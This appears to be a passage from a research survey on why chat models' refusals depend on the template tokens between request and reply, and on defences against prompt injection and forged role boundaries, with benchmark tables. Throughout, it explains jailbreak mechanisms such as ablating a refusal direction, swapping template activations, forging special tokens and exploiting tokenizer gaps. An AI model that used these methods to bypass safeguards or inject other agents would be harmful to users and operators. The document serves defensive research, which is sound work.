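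The edit might also remove a more general signal that the text is an instruction. The model would then stop complying even if it had identified the source correctly before the edit. A game like the one by Li and colleagues could check for this, because the right move depends on the source and no one gives an order. If the edit stopped the injection but didn't change the model's moves in the game, the result would not be evidence of misreading. The test should also include openly conflicting system and user messages, because the same model may misread the source of a forged exchange but disobey a developer's message whose source it identified correctly.

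## Why refusal depends on the tokens between request and reply

In several chat models, a signal that controls whether the model refuses a harmful request appears at the marker tokens between the user's last word and the model's first.

### The template region

In Qwen's format, five tokens follow the user's message: the turn-end marker, a line break, the turn-start marker, the word "assistant" and another line break. These fixed tokens are called the template region. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also have five such tokens, while Llama 2 has only a closing instruction tag.

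The template tokens between the request and the reply can attend to the whole request, whereas the marker that opens the user's message can't attend to any of it, because attention excludes later tokens. These template tokens are the same in every chat, so any difference in their activations between two conversations must come from the earlier text. The model also predicts the first word of the reply from the activations at the last template token. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", so before a refusal, those activations must usually already favor it. Safety training rewards these openings, which always follow the same few tokens, so the model can easily learn to form the decision there.

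### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave researchers a simple way to find refusal in a model's activations. They gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at each layer and each token of the template region. For every combination of layer and token, they computed

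r = average activation for harmful instructions − average activation for harmless ones.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens yields 160 such vectors. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing. The effect held in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

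This showed that a single direction can control refusal, but not that refusal forms in the template region. The search for the direction covered only that region, and the intervention changed the activations at every token.

### Replacing what the region contains

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested the region between request and reply and argue that models rely on it too heavily when making safety decisions. They studied six chat models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

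They first measured attention from the last template token. With harmful requests, some heads shifted much of their attention from the request to the template region. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful. On average in that model, the template region's share of attention rose by 4.5 percentage points and the request's share fell by 5. Llama 2 fits the argument less well. The request lost 17.8 points, but 15 went to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink, and only 2.5 to the template region.

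Leong and colleagues also intervened on the models, because attention alone does not establish influence. They replaced the information that attention heads draw from either the request or the template region of a harmful input with the corresponding information from a harmless input, leaving the other part unchanged. They measured the effect by scoring how closely the final activation resembled that of a harmless request, a score that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. Replacing the template region's information in a few important heads moved the score substantially towards the harmless level. Replacing the request's information had much less effect in most models, even across many heads.

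The experiment shows where the last token gets its information about harm. The words of the request still matter, because the template tokens kept the information they had already taken from those words.

When Leong and colleagues replaced the region's information with that from a harmless request throughout each reply, the models complied with many requests they would otherwise have refused. One of these replies opened with "A simple math problem!", although the request had nothing to do with mathematics, so part of the harmless request had apparently carried over. The region therefore seems to hold a summary of what the user wants as well as a judgment about safety. This agrees with Minder and colleagues' finding that much of what chat training adds is located at the template tokens. Leong and colleagues did not compare refusal with other choices, such as which language to answer in. Those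 choices may depend on the region just as heavily.

### A second check during the reply

If refusal depends mainly on one check before the reply begins, a request that gets past it may meet no further resistance. Leong and colleagues tried to detach the safety behaviour from the region by repeating the check as the model writes. They found that probes trained to detect harmful requests in the template region also recognised harmful text in the first 50 tokens of a reply. At each new token, their method changes the activation *x* as follows:

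x becomes x + αd if x · d > λ, and otherwise stays the same.

Here *d* is the probe's direction, which points towards harmfulness, and λ is a threshold halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless replies. The strength α is 1 for Llama 3 and 0.7 for Gemma 2. Strengthening the signal of harm tends to make the model refuse partway through its reply. The table shows how often the two models complied with harmful requests under three kinds of attack.

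| Attack | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B, with check | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The improvement is large, but it is only weak evidence that the template region caused the original failure, because checking the reply could help regardless of the cause. Leong and colleagues do not report how often the check interrupts harmless replies. They call the check a proof of concept because it leaves the model's weights, and any shortcut stored in them, unchanged. A later method, *HARC* (2026), uses fine-tuning to link recognition of harm to refusal in both the prompt and the reply.

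### Recognising harm and refusing it

That link can fail because a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first observed that chat models refuse harmful requests significantly less often when the template region is missing. They then compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template region.

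Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so most examples cannot separate the signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated them using cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

| Request | At the end of the request, the activation resembles | At the end of the template region, the activation resembles |
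|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Other harmful requests | Requests that the model accepts |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Other harmless requests | Requests that the model refuses |

A direction computed at the first position therefore tracks harm, while one computed at the second tracks refusal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

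To test what each direction does, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post about the work, objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce refusal-like words. That weakens the refusal result as evidence, since "No" was already the right answer and a push towards such words would not change it. The harmfulness result is convincing, because a push towards refusal cannot explain a switch to "Certainly".

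Other studies suggest that some failures occur after the model recognizes harm. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the layers that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, 99% and 100% of harmful prompts fell into groups containing only harmful prompts, so failures to refuse probably arose later. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.946, yet changing which later layers the model ran could reverse a refusal.

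Chat training may shift refusal-related activity to the boundary between request and reply. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) compares base and chat versions of Qwen3 in four sizes on the same harmful prompt. In the base models, a neuron linked to refusal was already active on the harmful words, while in the chat models it responded strongly at the start of the assistant's turn.

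### How influence moves through the layers

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, traced this movement by intervening at different depths. They paired each harmful request that the model refused with a disguised version that it answered, then looked for the smallest set of changes to the disguised version's activations that would restore the refusal.

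Each change sets one feature at one token to its value in the refused version. The method estimates how much closer each possible change would bring the model's next-word probabilities to those of the refused version. It makes the most promising change, recalculates the estimates and repeats. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average, whereas two earlier methods usually failed after 20.

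At layer 3, most of the chosen changes were in the request. At layer 7, neither the request nor the template region clearly dominated. By layer 15, about halfway through the model, most were in the template region, and Gemma 2 2B gave similar results.

Part of this pattern follows from how transformers work. In the first few layers, the template tokens contain little information about the request, so there is little in them to change. Every decision about the reply must also eventually reach the last template token. It is more informative that the shift is well under way by the middle layers. This fits the sequence suggested by Zhao and colleagues' two signals, in which the model detects harm in the request and then turns this into a refusal at the template tokens.

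The region can also include punctuation inside the request. In the middle layers, the changes that Kumar and Ahuja's method selected inside the request were mostly at punctuation. In a single example on Gemma 2 2B, Leong and colleagues found that a quotation mark at the end of a request influenced refusal much as the template tokens did. They suggest that models store summaries at punctuation because those tokens carry little meaning of their own.

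### What an altered boundary could disrupt

This sequence suggests several ways in which a boundary could affect refusal. If the region is missing, the model may detect harm but lack the tokens where it normally turns that detection into a refusal. If the markers are different, heads that attend to the usual ones may gather less information. A forged boundary could cause the genuine region to summarise only the text after the forgery. Repeated markers add positions that carry little information about the request, which could dilute what the region gathers. These are inferences, and the studies above did not trace any of these effects from the altered marker to the reply.

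*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues) found that departures from the expected template weaken refusal. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated end-of-text tokens shift the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, and vice versa. An earlier version of that paper, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), indicates that a long enough run of invented earlier examples can also weaken refusal.

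The model can still answer a request followed by repeated end-of-text tokens, so it cannot be discarding everything before them, although Yu and colleagues call the effect "context segmentation". The shift in both directions looks more like a blurred distinction between harmful and harmless than a clean break between documents. Attention sinks may contribute, though creating them with repeated words took hundreds of copies. Invented examples must work differently, since they leave the template region intact and change only the information available to it.

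### Whether unfamiliar input is explanation enough

A simpler explanation for all of these effects is that refusal might fail on any input that looks strange enough, because safety training uses ordinary text in one template. Kumar and Ahuja note that attackers also hide harmful intent with encodings or less common languages, neither of which requires changing the template.

Strangeness could explain why refusal weakens when the template changes, but it cannot explain the results from ordinary requests in the correct template. There, Leong and colleagues found that the region between request and reply had a large influence, and Zhao and colleagues found two signals. The two accounts are compatible, because training with only one template does not require a model to learn a refusal that works without it.

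In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, formatted either with the chat template or as plain text. They tested every model with the chat template. For each model, the table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the benchmark where that share rose most.

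| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Trained on plain text | Trained with the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Training with the template thus did more damage even though it made the test format more familiar, so unfamiliar formatting can't explain the result. Harmless training may teach the model to comply whenever it sees the template tokens, overwriting some of the behavior that safety training tied to them. But the plain-text version lacked every chat marker, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tokens between request and reply.

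Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the cause is giving the template to both models, although they conclude that it is mainly the template given to the small one. On SORRY-Bench, 51.4% of requests succeeded when both the small Gemma model and the large model received the template, compared with 18.3% when only the small model received it and 16.9% when only the large model did. Perhaps the small model learns less overall when the formats differ.

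Interventions on activations also need better controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied models that had stopped refusing because someone else had written the start of their reply. Inserting the average activation of harmful requests where the reply begins restored refusal in every case, but so did inserting the average for harmless requests, because the insertion itself disrupted the reply under way. Leong and colleagues' replacement experiment would be more convincing with a similar control, using substitute information from a different harmful request. If the model still complied, disruption would be the better explanation.

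Researchers could separate the accounts by altering the template region in one test and text before the request in another. The two changes should be equally unfamiliar to the model, as measured by the rise in its loss. If only unfamiliarity matters, both should weaken refusal equally. If the region has a special role, altering it should weaken refusal more, and the signal of harm at the end of the request should survive. Copying normal activations back into the region should then restore refusal, while copying activations from an unrelated harmless chat should not. None of these studies makes the full comparison, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity.

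### Older models and models that reason

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Arditi and colleagues used the first Qwen, Yi and Gemma chat models along with Llama 2 and 3. The newest models Leong and colleagues tested were from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The activation shifts caused by repeated end-of-text tokens were observed in Llama 2 and the first Gemma. Kumar and Ahuja restored refusals in the newer Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, but they report where the influence lies only for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

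Models that reason before answering may depend less on the template tokens between request and reply. Those tokens come before the reasoning, so the model can reconsider the request at length before it writes the answer. However, it may also trust text that imitates its own reasoning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) collected refusals from reasoning models, keeping only those that held under every template tested. This shows that such refusals exist, but not how common they are.

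Even without separate reasoning, the template region does not always determine whether the model refuses, because changes early in the reply can still affect the outcome. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also reports tests that added only a signal of harm instead of replacing the whole activation. Adding it over the supplied opening and roughly the next seven tokens restored refusal in 42% of cases. Adding it later restored refusal in only 6%, even at twice the strength.

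## Whether training or design can make boundaries reliable

The software that assembles a conversation has information about where every piece of text came from. The remedies below either pass more of that information to the model or use it to check the model from outside. They strengthen different cues, so their results also provide evidence about which cues models use.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cue it should strengthen | Tested on forged boundaries? |
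|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding markers in outside text as ordinary tokens | Token ids | Special tokens | Yes |
| Training on planted instructions | The model's weights | The role given by the template | Yes |
| Adding a role signal to every token | The vectors that enter the first layer | A new cue that text cannot imitate | Not for learned offsets; no separate result for rotation |
| Giving each role its own stream | The layout of the input | A new cue that text cannot imitate | No |
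| Comparing the true role with a probe's reading | Nothing in the model | None, since it only detects errors | Yes |

### Encoding forged markers as ordinary text

If software splits every marker inside a message into ordinary tokens, special tokens can come only from the template. In the fixed-text comparison, this splitting made injections far less successful on three of four model families, as the special-token view predicts. But splitting does not make a model rely on the special tokens, and it helped little on Qwen3-8B.

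Many deployments apply this remedy incompletely, because Hugging Face's splitting option skips markers that a model's configuration does not flag as special. To measure how much the option misses, Zhan and colleagues audited the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. They encoded each model's added tokens with the option on and off, then counted the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning that an attacker could place in a message and that were still encoded as single ids.

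The 400 models share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option leaves at least one such marker untouched, with a median of four. Qwen3 has six and DeepSeek-V3.1 has thirteen, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have none.

The untouched markers affect behaviour. On the four models tested, a forged tool result built only from these markers succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often with reserved ids than with ordinary tokens. The increase was larger for a false system message, at 18 to 51 points.

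Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that closes this gap. It tokenizes trusted and untrusted text separately and ignores markers in the untrusted part. A simpler version, which called the tokenizer's inner splitting routine directly, silently dropped leading spaces and emoji, but the full version changed no tokens in 562 ordinary tool outputs. Agents completed 69.0% of harmless tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That difference could be due to chance, and the test could easily have missed a real loss of less than about 14 points. A determined attacker regains much of the success that this encoding removes.

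### Training models to ignore planted instructions

StruQ and SecAlign put trusted instructions and untrusted data in separately marked parts of the prompt, then fine-tune the model on examples with an extra instruction planted in the data. In an example from *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), the real instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specify that the function should check whether a number is prime. The planted instruction is to say whether dinosaurs exist, and the model should reply with the function instead.

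StruQ raises the probability of the right reply, *y*₁, to the prompt *x*, by minimising −log p(*y*₁ | *x*). SecAlign also lowers the probability of the wrong reply, *y*₂, which here is the answer about dinosaurs. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*) ) ] ).

Here π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, β is 0.1, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the wrong reply *e*^20 times less likely and leaves the right one unchanged, the input to σ becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

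The term for the wrong reply matters because a language model has a vast number of possible replies, so making the right one more likely may lower the probability of many others but hardly affect the one the attacker wants. On the original Llama 7B, the average log-probability of the wrong reply fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. SecAlign cut the success rate of the best handwritten injections from more than half to zero. Algorithm-optimised injections succeeded in up to 89% and 97% of cases on the two undefended models. StruQ reduced these figures to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%.

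Some of the handwritten injections forged boundaries by placing an invented reply and a new instruction after imitation markers. A tenth of SecAlign's training examples did the same, but with different markers from those in the test, so the models had learned more than a list of formats. They also could not have relied on the wording of the planted instructions, because these came from the same collection as the genuine ones.

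Models trained with SecAlign could still rely on position, the shortcut described earlier, because its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on such examples learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, even when it came from the user. When asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

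Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data. It also replaces training replies written by an older model with replies that the model itself generated before it was fine-tuned. The table compares the two methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The SEP benchmark places an unrelated instruction in the data. The last row uses injections optimised against each model.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
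|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, user's tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, successful injections | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, successful injections | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP, successful injections | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Optimised injections | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against injections on AgentDojo means little, because the model hardly completed any tasks. When both versions used the new training replies, changing only where the planted instructions appeared raised task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. It is unclear why this result exceeds the original model's, and the improvement is specific to this model. On Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign lowered task completion from 89.7% to 87.6% and cut successful injections from 26.7% to 2.2%.

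The model could still have learned another shortcut, obeying whichever instruction came first, because the genuine instruction came before the data in every training example. The agent results are evidence against this, since the model carries out the user's request even though it comes after a system message full of instructions. The model also ignored every injection in the middle of news articles, although training had placed injections only at the start or end of the data. When told to rewrite commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

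We would expect these results from a model that uses the role label, but they do not show which part of the label it uses. Zhan and colleagues suggest testing this by applying their fixed-text comparison to StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign models, but have not done so. The choice of training examples probably matters as much as the loss, because training against one kind of forgery transferred poorly to another in the experiments on Qwen3.5-27B. Optimised injections still succeed nearly half the time on the 70B model.

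### Giving every token a role

Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks the untrusted text within the prompt. These marks are part of the text, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) warns that delimiters in outside content can interfere with such methods. Its method instead attaches the role to each token's vector before the first layer, where nothing in the text can change it.

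A simple way to do this is to add a learned vector for each role:

input vector = token vector + role vector.

Instructional segment embedding (ISE), by Tong Wu and colleagues, works this way, as do the role embeddings that Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman proposed in January 2025. ASIDE uses a fixed rotation instead. It leaves the vectors of instruction tokens alone, divides the numbers in each data token's vector into pairs, and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

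(a, b) becomes (−b, a).

A vector that begins (3, 1) therefore begins (−1, 3) when the word appears in data. The new vector has the same length and is at right angles to the original, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation adds no parameters to learn, so developers can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune the model to use it.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no planted instructions among them. The comparison models had special tokens around the instructions and the data, and a prompt explaining which was which, so their results also show how well marking alone works. The table gives average injection success rates. BIPIA is a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, and the StruQ tests use tasks that are either similar to or different from the training data.

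| Test | Markers and a prompt | Learned offset (ISE) | Rotation (ASIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, similar tasks | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, different tasks | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The rotation helped on all four tests, while the learned offset made little difference on three and did worse on the fourth. Results differed greatly between models. On the last test, nearly all of the rotation's benefit came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the other four models averaged about 50% with markers and 49% with the rotation. The Qwen3 figures are also uncertain because that model's results with markers varied widely between training runs.

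Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B suggest why the rotation worked better than the learned offset. With either method, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input. In later layers, probe accuracy with the offset fell to roughly the level of the model with markers alone, while accuracy with the rotation remained the highest of the versions tested.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this signal. They gave the injected text the vectors used for instructions instead of those used for data, and the model carried out the injections almost twice as often. The words and their order stayed the same, so neither style nor position can explain the change.

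Even so, many injections succeed on models whose activations clearly distinguish data from instructions. Missing information about the source therefore explains only some of the failures, and training also has to make the model use that information. The training examples contained no planted instructions, so they did little to teach the models to ignore commands in the data.

None of this shows how well such signals withstand forged boundaries. Edelman and colleagues point out that the tests of ISE, role embeddings, and the position gaps used by Wang and colleagues did not include forged special tokens. The ASIDE scores above do not separate forged boundaries from other injections.

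### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with a separate stream of tokens for each role, like the columns of a table. At each step, the model reads the next token from every input stream and writes one to every output stream. A token at step *t* can attend to tokens from earlier steps in any stream. The model numbers positions separately in each stream and adds a learned vector for that stream to its tokens, much as ISE does. This makes turn markers unnecessary, and nothing a user types can put text into the system's stream.

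For each of two pretrained Qwen models, the researchers fine-tuned one version with separate streams and another with the same data joined into one sequence. The training data contained no injections.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one sequence | Qwen2.5-7B, streams | Qwen3-4B, one sequence | Qwen3-4B, streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, similar tasks | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Tensor Trust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
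| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

Successful injections fell by nearly half on the StruQ tasks but hardly at all on Gandalf, where a user tries to talk the model into revealing a secret. This user doesn't need to impersonate anyone, so identifying the source of text more reliably may not help the model much.

The streams simultaneously change the token vectors, the position numbers and the order in which text arrives, so the comparison does not show which change caused the improvement. The security tests had streams for the system, the user and the assistant but none for tools, so they did not cover a web page posing as the user, nor did they include forged special tokens. Su and colleagues add that their models are small and had very little training compared with commercial ones.

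### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

Software can also look for signs that the model has mistaken where text came from. If a linear probe classifies part of a tool result as coming from the user or the assistant, the software can flag that part before the agent acts.

Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on mock conversations filled with random tokens. The messages have a median length of 40 tokens, and the turns follow a realistic order, so a tool result always follows a tool call. The probe learns to separate tool output from everything else using the activations of all layers. The researchers report that random tokens worked best, which surprised them, but do not explain why. A plausible reason is that with random tokens, only the structure of the conversation reveals the role.

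On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes detected more than 99% of injections with no false alarms. They outperformed probes trained directly to recognise injections, even when that training included examples much like those in the test. The software scores each tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker cannot lower the score by padding the injection with harmless text.

The test injections ranged from text that only imitated a user's wording to complete forged exchanges, so a probe trained only on structure also responded to content. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that style and tags affect the same representation of role, at least in the directions a probe measures.

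Edelman and colleagues measured the detection rate only on injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. They left out the rest on the grounds that the model can handle those itself. They found no false alarms in about 2,200 harmless runs and conversations, but they chose the threshold on the same data. If the true rate were one false alarm in 2,000, a sample of that size could easily contain none, but a million conversations would produce about 500.

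Another limit is that the method detects only injections that imitate a role, and better training of the probe would not change this. If an agent correctly recognises text from a web page as tool output but is persuaded to follow it anyway, the true and perceived roles match, so the probe detects nothing. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers do not.

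### What developers deploy

Anthropic uses linear probes to detect and flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, according to Edelman and colleagues' account of the model's July 2026 system card. From that description, the probes appear to classify injections rather than compare true and perceived roles. Meta has released the weights of its 8B and 70B Meta-SecAlign models for commercial use. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4o mini on the instruction hierarchy, and in the SecAlign tests, injections telling that model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded only 1% of the time.

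Other protections work outside the model. CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted data away from the part of an agent that decides which steps to take, so it does not depend on the model finding every boundary.

The Meta-SecAlign study also tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025, with any defences their developers had built in. In these tests, a tool returned the injected text. The table shows the share of injections that succeeded.

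| Model | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 27.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.2% | 2.3% | 74.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted nearly all injections in agent tasks but followed most of the unrelated instructions in SEP. A model that ignored every instruction in tool output would resist both. These two may have learned to recognise typical attacks on agents, or their developers may have considered it harmless to answer an extra question. Either way, resisting AgentDojo's standard injections is weak evidence that a model keeps track of who is speaking.
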